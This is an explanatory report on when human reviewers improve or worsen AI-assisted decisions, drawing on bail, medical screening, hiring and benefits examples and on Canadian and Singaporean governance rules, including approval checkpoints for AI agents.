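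Campagner and colleagues define a condition called Human Correction, which holds if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision followed the clinician's first judgement instead of the AI's. Meehl proposed a similar count for the exceptions that clinicians declare.

Radiologists who kept to their own view of a knee scan were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so Human Correction failed. It held in colorectal endoscopy, where clinicians who kept to their own view were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. These counts are smaller than the override counts because they exclude cases in which a clinician first agreed with the AI and then switched to a different answer.

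If clinicians never abandon an answer they share with the AI, they override it only by keeping their first judgement. Human Correction then means that correct overrides outnumber harmful ones, so the combination beats the AI. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is also more accurate than the clinicians, Human Correction is necessary and sufficient for synergy, meaning that the combination beats both. If the clinicians are more accurate, the combination beats both if and only if they are right more often than not when they switch to the AI's answer. That condition held in all seven studies.

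Human Correction failed in the four studies that showed a loss, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. The counts fit another explanation at least as well. The clinicians in those studies often overrode the AI, and most of those overrides were wrong. A more accurate AI also leaves fewer errors to find, so the same habit of disagreeing does more harm. Telling such reviewers to be more sceptical could make their results worse.

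### When one error costs more than another

So far each error has counted the same, but a missed tumour usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan. Let r be the number of times more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. The reviewer reduces total harm when:

r × (misses prevented − misses caused) > false alarms caused − false alarms prevented

The published counts for the knee scans don't separate misses from false alarms, so the following split is invented. Suppose that in 150 of the 203 correct overrides the radiologists found a lesion the AI had missed, and in the other 53 they cancelled a false alarm. In the 249 harmful overrides, suppose they dismissed a real lesion 60 times and raised a false alarm 189 times. They then prevented a net 90 misses and added a net 136 false alarms. If both kinds of error count equally, they did worse than the AI by 46 errors. But they did better than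 the AI if a miss is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm, and much better if it is five times as harmful.

The colorectal result could change in the other direction. In the extreme case where every correct override cancelled a false alarm and every harmful override caused a miss, the gain would disappear once a miss did more than 2.8 times as much harm as a false alarm.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test which weights favour each arrangement and which leave the question open. An office could publish that break-even point with its results. The people who set its criteria should choose the weight before they see the results, or they could pick one that supports the system they already prefer.

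Counting misses separately can also reveal a problem that doesn't show in the total. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a design in which a medical AI withholds the predictions most likely to mislead clinicians. The design reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased the number of missed diagnoses.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

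Two meta-analyses by the same team pool far more evidence than seven medical studies provide. They report each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by ten points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text or images, and found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies.

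| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Combination against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Results behind that second comparison | 370 | 171 |

As the last row shows, fewer than one in ten of the newer results include how the AI performed alone, so most of the recent experiments cannot show whether adding a person improved the decisions.

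The 2024 analysis also gives the best clue to when a reviewer helps. Combining people with the AI worked better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Combinations lost accuracy on average when people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does, and did better when people created something, such as a text or picture. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

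The newer analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. It also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the task, which suggests that an office might do better to divide the work than to have a person check all of it. These findings are exploratory because the experiments differ in many ways at once, and nobody randomly assigned the features that seem to matter.

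Several things limit how directly the averages apply to an office. Results varied enormously between experiments. The standard for comparison is slightly too high because it uses whichever of people or AI scored better, which is partly a matter of luck. In the comparison with people alone, the smaller recent experiments reported larger gains, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. AI agents also searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the 2026 update, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only about 30 papers at each stage. Removing outlying experiments reduced the loss against the better performer from −0.35 to −0.20.

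The update also excluded simple predictive models like the one in the benefits office, so the 2024 figures, though older, are closer to that case. Neither average can replace a test with the office's own caseworkers, claims and time limits.

### Discrimination in hiring and lending

A reviewer could improve overall accuracy while treating one group worse. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in three steps.

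First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict those results. The "generic" models used data that included gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly. The "fair" models left out both characteristics. Finally, each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, a generic model, or no model. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

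Professionals without AI tended to favour women and Germans. Those using the fair model showed no preference for women but still favoured Germans. Those using the generic model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Professionals followed both models equally, even though the researchers had told users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The advice influenced the professionals only slightly. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Whichever model they had, most would have earned significantly more by always following it, but they earned no more with AI than without it. So these reviewers let some of the model's bias into their decisions and lost most of its accuracy.

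The experiment simplified real hiring. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant, risked a few euros, and did not have to work with the person they chose. The fair model could also have picked up gender indirectly through income. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should oversee the whole process, including their own rules and results, instead of relying on individual reviewers.

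An office can check for this problem by counting overrides separately for each group. Suppose caseworkers make 300 correct and 200 harmful overrides in total, but 40 correct and 90 harmful ones for claimants with a psychiatric diagnosis. Their overrides reduce errors by 100 overall but increase them by 50 for that group, which the office would miss if it looked only at the total.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

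The largest test of overrides in real decisions comes from bail courts in a big mid-Atlantic US city. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases, including more than half of those where it recommended detention.

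A judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore set the algorithm's threshold to match each judge's release rate, so if she released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would too. They then compared how many of the defendants released by the judge and by the algorithm would miss court or be arrested again.

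Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and also tended to produce smaller racial disparities.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Estimates for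 individual judges are too uncertain to use in a staff review, but as a group, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about judges who listen to the defendant first. It also leaves out the value of being heard, because it measures only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, which is the sole basis for the decision under local law.

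Pressure on judges may change how often they override an algorithm without making them better at choosing when to do so. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed more of the algorithm's recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct among released defendants hardly changed.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance decided whether the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

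The two studies treated strictness differently, which helps reconcile their results. The Wisconsin study, which used interim data, evaluated the algorithm's recommendations without adjusting for strictness. In cases the judge decided without help, the algorithm would have required cash bail about 36% of the time, compared with 25% for the judge. The other study removed differences in strictness before making its comparison. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still have a threshold that is too harsh. If an office's model performs worse than its caseworkers, the office should try another threshold before concluding that it needs a person to correct each case.

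### When nobody sees the right answer

A court learns whether a released defendant returns to court, but it can't learn whether a detained defendant would have returned. Lenders likewise can't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, an office can check only some of its overrides by waiting for the outcome.

Counting only the people a judge releases gives the wrong answer, because they differ from those she detains. A safer method is to calculate the result twice, first assuming that every detained person would have behaved well and then that none would have. In the bail study, the two results were too far apart to be useful, since anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could have been worse than the algorithm.

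Angelova and colleagues narrowed it by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants, and the lenient ones released many people whom the others would have detained. The researchers followed the trend from strict judges to lenient ones to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge released everybody. Their estimate was 14.7%, lower than the 15.9% among defendants the judges actually released. It could be off by about two points in either direction, so it doesn't prove that the judges detained the wrong people, but it provides no evidence that they picked out the risky ones.

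The Wisconsin trial used a second method, which works even if all the judges are equally strict. Judges received a recommendation in randomly chosen cases, so the groups with and without one should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. Any increase in the share of correct releases therefore implies an equal fall in the share of wrongful detentions, which can't be observed directly.

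Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Without the recommendation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 560 | 590 |
| Released and did not | 140 | 130 |
| Detained, result unknown | 300 | 280 |

Per 1,000 cases, wrongful releases fell by 10 and correct releases rose by 30. The rise in correct releases means that wrongful detentions fell by 30, so the recommendation prevented 40 errors in total. The court can work this out without knowing how many of the 300 or 280 detained defendants were safe to release. The method fails if the recommendation affects defendants other than through the judge's decision, for example if the judge reads it aloud and frightens them into turning up.

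It also can't give an exact figure for the AI alone, because some people the AI would have released stayed in jail in both groups. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits, which are closer together when the judge and the AI mostly agree.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why it is difficult to fill in the missing results from people with similar records who were released. The judge may have acted on something the records leave out. If she detained one of two men with identical files because he had threatened a witness in front of her, the released man's good behaviour reveals little about how the detained man would have behaved. Noticing such things is one of the main reasons for having a judge, but an exact estimate has to assume that they don't matter.

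A lender can test its refusals in a way that a court mostly cannot, by approving a small random sample of the applications it would normally refuse, keeping the loans small, and seeing how many people repay. This costs some money but gives direct evidence about both the software and the staff.

The benefits office is in a better position than either, because a full investigation can establish whether a refused claimant met the legal test. It should investigate a random sample of grants and refusals, and the investigators should not know what the model or the caseworker decided. Two investigators should independently examine some of the same claims. If they disagree on 15% of them, the office can learn very little from a one-point difference between the model and the caseworkers, and clearer criteria would probably help claimants more than a larger test.

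## Choosing the point at which the person acts

If a test shows that caseworkers correct the model well on some claims and badly on others, the office can have them act at different points for different claims. Suppose the office's improved model gets 500 of the 10,000 claims wrong, down from 1,000. It recommends refusing 3,000 claims, and a caseworker still needs half an hour on average to read a file.

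| What the person does | Reading time a year | Who waits for a person | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each claim, then sees the model's recommendation | At least 5,000 hours | Every claimant | She abandons a correct judgement, or keeps a wrong one |
| Approves every recommendation | 5,000 hours if she reads the files | Every claimant | Rubber-stamping |
| Decides only the claims the model refers | 1,000 hours for 2,000 claims | Claimants the model is unsure about | She never sees the model's confident mistakes |
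| Alone may refuse, while the model may grant | 1,500 hours for 3,000 claims | Claimants the model would refuse | Nobody notices wrongful grants |
| Checks a random sample afterwards | 250 hours for 500 claims | Nobody | She finds errors only after the letters have gone out |
| Hears appeals | 200 hours for 400 appeals, more with hearings | Refused claimants who appeal | Many people with valid claims never appeal |
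| Sets the threshold and can stop the model | A few days each quarter | Nobody, unless she stops it | She sees totals and misses individual mistakes |

If a caseworker is going to read the whole file, she may as well judge it before she sees the recommendation. This takes little more work than approving recommendations, since approval saves much work only when she reads less. It also leaves a record of what she thought without the model, which the office needs for testing.

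Breast screening is an example of people judging first. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than the conventional procedure, but it did not reduce the radiologists' initial reading.

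An office may let a model grant claims but leave refusals to caseworkers, because wrongful refusals do more harm than wrongful approvals. But a caseworker then knows that the model would have refused every claim she sees, and she may come to expect a refusal. The office can mix in some claims that the model would grant, without telling her which ones.

A sample does little to protect individual claimants. If the office checks 500 claims at random, it will find about 25 of the model's 500 errors. A sample is mainly useful for measuring how often the model is wrong.

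Chiodo and colleagues suggest that people who can only stop a system are especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage or perceived authority to halt it. A supervisor whose only control stops all 10,000 claims may also hesitate to use it for a fault that affects 50 of them. She needs a way to stop the model for one diagnosis or one type of letter.

### Referring the least certain claims

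A model that scores claims from 0 to 100 usually gives some indication of its confidence. If the office refuses claims below 40, a score of 38 or 41 is a close call, while a score of 3 or 95 is not. The office can send the close calls to caseworkers and let the model decide the rest.

Suppose the office checks this ranking against old claims and finds that the model's errors fall as follows:

| | Claims | Model's errors | Model's error rate |
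|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 2,000 | 340 | 17% |
| The rest | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |

If caseworkers decide the 2,000 referred claims and get 10% of them wrong, they make 200 errors where the model would have made 340. The model still makes 160 errors on the other claims, so the total falls from 500 to 360.

If caseworkers get a fraction e of the referred claims wrong, total errors are 2,000e + 160. When e is 340 ÷ 2,000, or 17%, this equals the 500 errors the model makes on its own. If caseworkers got 20% of the referred claims wrong, the total would rise to 560.

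The office has to measure e on referred claims, because these are probably harder for people too. Caseworkers who get 10% of all claims wrong could easily get more than 17% of the difficult ones wrong.

Reading 2,000 files takes 1,000 hours, which is 4,000 hours less than reading all 10,000 files. If the difficult files take an hour each, the saving falls to 3,000 hours.

Having caseworkers read every claim could also produce more errors. The model is wrong on only 2% of the 8,000 claims it classifies with high confidence, or 160 claims. If caseworkers decided those claims too and got 4% wrong, they would make 320 errors. Adding the 200 errors on the difficult claims would bring the total to 520, more than the model would make alone.

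The office can decide how many claims to refer by comparing the model's error rate with the caseworkers' on the next batch. If the model would get 60 of the next 1,000 claims wrong and caseworkers would get 80 wrong, the office should stop at 2,000. That rule treats all errors as equally harmful. An office that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful grants could have caseworkers read all 3,000 recommended refusals, plus any recommended grants among the 2,000 least certain claims. If there are 1,200 such grants, caseworkers read 4,200 files in 2,100 hours.

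Referral divides the work between people and software, which fits Vaccaro and colleagues' tentative finding that people and AI do better on different parts of a task. It also leaves 8,000 decisions automated. An office in the EU or Britain would need a legal basis for automating them, which is harder to find because the office uses medical reports.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Referral fails when the model makes a mistake without signalling uncertainty. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases, since many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their competence. Even a system that detects its own uncertainty may carry on unless its designers have built in a rule for handing over to a person. The EDPS cites a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so the truck could not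 trigger a handover.

A hospital might redesign its report, causing the benefits office's model to read the wrong box. The model could then give some valid claims scores close to zero and refuse them. Suppose it still makes 500 errors in total, but only 140 are among the 2,000 least certain claims and 360 among the rest. Caseworkers who get 10% of the 2,000 referred claims wrong now make 200 errors where the model would have made 140. The combined total for caseworkers and model rises to 560, and the break-even error rate falls from 17% to 7%. A manager who watches only the model's overall accuracy would see no change, because the model alone would still make 500 errors.

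Errors of this kind occur in breast screening. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its lowest risk score to 26 of 1,254 breast cancers. Of these, 23 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so radiologists had not caught them at screening either. Radiologists had found the other three. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would, so it doesn't show how many women such errors would affect.

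An office can detect a rise in errors by checking a random sample of the claims the model didn't refer to a person. With 160 errors among 8,000 claims, a sample of 400 should contain about eight. If errors rose to 360, the sample should contain about 18, enough to prompt an investigation. The office can also refer some claims whatever the model's confidence, such as those with missing pages or a diagnosis that was rare in the training data.

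### How Swedish radiologists divided the work

The largest randomised test of such a division of labour is MASAI, a breast screening trial in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

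*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of the mammograms in the AI group scored 10. At least one radiologist read every image, and the AI could not clear a woman or call her back for tests on its own.

For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the image before turning the marks on. They could see the overall score from the start. The researchers intended the score to influence the reading, so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

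Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The first four rows below come from Hernström and colleagues and the last three from the 2026 paper.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
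| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. Screening can find more tumours without finding the dangerous ones any earlier, so it is important to also check the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. That rate was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

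The radiologists used their own judgment when the AI flagged a mammogram. It flagged 655 as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of the women. Hernström and colleagues credit such decisions with keeping false alarms low.

The trial did not measure how the AI would have performed alone, so it can't establish human–AI synergy. It also tested the whole procedure at once, so its results don't separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the second reader. Only 16 radiologists took part, most of them very experienced, and they used one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines.

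An office that copied MASAI might not save as much time. Swedish screening saved readings because two people had previously read every image, whereas the benefits office has only one caseworker per claim. A score of 10 also indicates suspected cancer rather than uncertainty, so people in MASAI gave extra attention to the cases most likely to be serious. Under referral by confidence, they would give it to the cases where the model's confidence is lowest.

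*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two trials that divided the work differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, screening found about as many cancers or more when AI replaced one of the two radiologists. In a Korean study where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review calculates an average across the three trials but advises against using it, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

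### Canada's impact levels

Few offices can run a trial of 106,000 people before choosing when a person should act, so some governments base the level of human involvement on risk. In its checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. Canada goes further by calculating a risk score.

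Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire about each automated decision system before they use it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions, worth up to 169 points, measure risk and cover topics such as the data, the algorithm, the effect on people's rights and whether a decision is reversible. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk. A department that earns at least 80% of those 77 points can deduct 15% from its risk score.

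| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software could decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people had to intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

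The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. An earlier draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the same division between levels but added that people should check the quality of Level I and II systems and be able to override their decisions. At the higher levels, people would have to review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments should check the final wording before relying on the draft.

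Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that assists an officer as well as software that decides alone. A department therefore can't avoid it by having an officer sign each decision.

The score depends heavily on judgement, though it looks precise. Suppose the benefits model scores 88 points, or 52%, which puts it at Level III. If the office earns the 15% deduction, the score falls to 74.8 points, or 44%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 rules, a person would no longer have to make the final decision, although a wrongful refusal would do the claimant the same harm. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower level.

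Each system also gets one level for everything it does, so a model that both grants and refuses benefits has the same level for both, even though refusals usually need more care. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* show that one benefits workload system scored 30, which put it at Level I with no peer review. That may be reasonable for a system that mostly sets the order of work, but a delayed claim can leave someone without money.

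Finally, the level doesn't depend on whether reviewers improve the decisions, so a Level III system needs a person to make the final decision even if tests show that caseworkers add errors. The requirement can still be justified if the claimant should be heard by a person, but then the department should give the caseworker time to hear her.

### Singapore's probability and severity matrix

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide whose second edition appeared in 2020, uses a simpler method. An organisation places each decision in a two-by-two matrix according to how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. A shop's product recommendations are unlikely to cause serious harm, so software can make them alone. A decision likely to cause severe harm calls for a person in the loop. The framework also recommends considering whether the harm is reversible and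 whether human involvement is practical. In high-speed finance, for example, it isn't practical to involve a person in each trade.

The organisation has to decide what counts as "likely" and "severe", and whose risk it is measuring. The benefits model may be wrong on 5% of all claims but on 30% of claims from people with a rare illness. If the office uses only the average error rate, it may put those claims in the wrong part of the matrix.

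Deciding whether a person should review the model's recommendations is especially difficult when the harm is rare but severe. Suppose the model is wrong on only one in 1,000 recommended refusals. A caseworker who catches that error but also wrongly reverses 1% of the correct refusals prevents one wrongful refusal and creates about ten wrongful grants. Her review does more good than harm only if a wrongful refusal is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrongful grant. The matrix is right to emphasize severity, but the office still needs to test how often the reviewer catches errors and how often she reverses correct refusals.

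### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents complicate the choice because they take many actions before reaching a result. Singapore published a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to set checkpoints where a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. Organisations still have to decide which actions need approval.

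*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "action control" for rules that apply at the moment an agent acts. It distinguishes between what an agent may read, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. An agent can therefore be allowed to draft a refusal letter without being allowed to send it.

The benefits office could sort its agent's actions like this:

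| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the claimant's file and calculate an award | No approval |
| Request hospital records | No approval, but only for the claimant in the file |
| Write to the claimant about a missing form | No approval for the first two letters |
| Pay an award | Approval above a set amount |
| Refuse a claim or change bank details | Approval every time |
| Delete a record | The agent has no permission to do this |

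Approving every step would mean 120,000 approvals a year, which would take 2,000 hours even at one minute each. If the office instead required approval only for 3,000 refusals, 500 large payments and 200 changes of bank details, there would be 3,700 approvals a year, or about 15 a day. The reviewer could spend half an hour on each, for a total of 1,850 hours. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue.

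The office could at first require approval for more kinds of action, then remove some of those requirements if its monitoring shows this is safe. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions may also misunderstand an instruction to stop.

When people approve classes of action, the permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. An agent with a limit of £1,000 per payment could make a mistaken payment of £9,000 in nine parts. The office therefore needs to limit totals, such as the amount an agent can pay to one account in a month, as well as single actions.

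An early mistake, such as fetching the wrong patient's records, can also pass through several steps that need no approval. When the agent proposes a refusal, the reviewer can catch the mistake only if the screen shows whose records the agent used.

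## Giving reviewers the means to disagree

A reviewer can correct an AI system only if her job allows it, wherever the office places her. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person who oversees an AI system must meet four conditions to reduce its risks. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change the outcome, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the case and the system to see what should change. She also needs self-control, so that she can stay attentive and act on her decisions, and fitting intentions, which means she wants to do the job properly.

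| Condition | What the benefits office must supply | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to change a single decision, and software that carries out the change | A caseworker grants a claim, but the overnight run sends the refusal letter anyway |
| Epistemic access | The whole file, a list of the model's known weaknesses, and time to read both | Caseworkers can explain a refusal only by quoting the score |
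| Self-control | Varied work, breaks and a queue of manageable length | Approvals get quicker through the afternoon, though the claims are no easier |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and appraisals that don't punish disagreement | Overrides drop at the end of the month, when managers count completed claims |

Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility. An office that withholds one of them and then blames the reviewer creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Reviewers may sense this themselves. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash.

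Whether reviewers want to see an explanation depends partly on how they are paid. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default. They were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

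Reviewers also become harder to keep motivated as the system improves, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. One reason is that mistakes become rarer. If the model is wrong on one claim in 20, a caseworker who checks carefully finds a mistake every day or two. If it is wrong on one in 200, she may check for weeks and find nothing. A bonus for each mistake she finds would then have to be ten times as large to make each check equally worthwhile.

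It may help reviewers to see that their interventions had some effect. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students for three months. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, but no change to the interface removed their doubt about their impact. A benefits office could tell each caseworker what happened after her overrides, including those that turned out to be wrong.

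### How automation bias arises

Checking a system that is usually right seldom finds errors, so people reasonably turn their attention elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues describe how this can become "learned carelessness" if nothing goes wrong for a while. An eye-tracking experiment on mammograms found a similar effect. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Readers also looked at slightly fewer points per second with the AI, 0.44 against 0.47, but such a small difference probably explains only part of the loss. On images where the AI raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared more women with it than without it, so they weren't simply copying it.

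Anchoring affects even attentive reviewers. A judge who sees a high risk score before reading the case tends to notice facts that fit the score and overlook those that don't.

Fear of blame can stop someone from correcting a mistake they have already spotted. If caseworkers must file a report when they override the AI but not when they agree with it, one who doubts a refusal may let it stand because she can't prove it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues therefore expect accountability to make people more careful in some offices and to backfire in others. Disagreement can be uncomfortable even when nobody is watching. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people who rejected conflicting AI advice lost more confidence than those who accepted it. An office can at least make the paperwork equal by asking caseworkers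 for a short reason whether or not they agree with the AI.

### Twenty-seven radiologists and a pretend AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. These ratings were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

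| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't predict what happens in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study didn't use a real AI product. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion.

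In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable on their own but only 23% with the AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak evidence that expertise fully protects reviewers, and it concerns false alarms rather than missed disease.

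### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

A crossover experiment in China measured both the benefits and the harms of a working AI system. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals judged whether knee MRI scans showed a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, in random order and with a 14-day break between rounds.

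| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sports medicine experts | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% |
| All 40 | 87.2% | 96.4% |

The AI corrected a clinician's mistake in 833 of the 8,000 pairs of readings, and in 132 it misled a clinician who had been right without it. It removed most of the clinicians' original mistakes, but those 132 cases of automation bias made up 45.5% of the mistakes they made with the AI.

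In the published breakdown, the AI alone was right in about 90.9% of readings. Clinicians overrode it correctly roughly 490 times and wrongly about 50 times, making them 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so this was human–AI synergy. But when the AI was wrong and clinicians had been right without it, they gave the wrong answer with it nearly one time in four.

The researchers then interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An office that asks its caseworkers whether they are biased towards the model should expect the same answer.

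### Testing the common remedies

The knee experiment included several safeguards. Before it began, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it when its confidence was low. The screen showed the AI's confidence as a number and a colour. Clinicians were still misled most often in a range where the AI's diagnoses were only 25% reliable. There was no group without these measures for comparison, so they may have prevented some errors, but they clearly didn't prevent enough.

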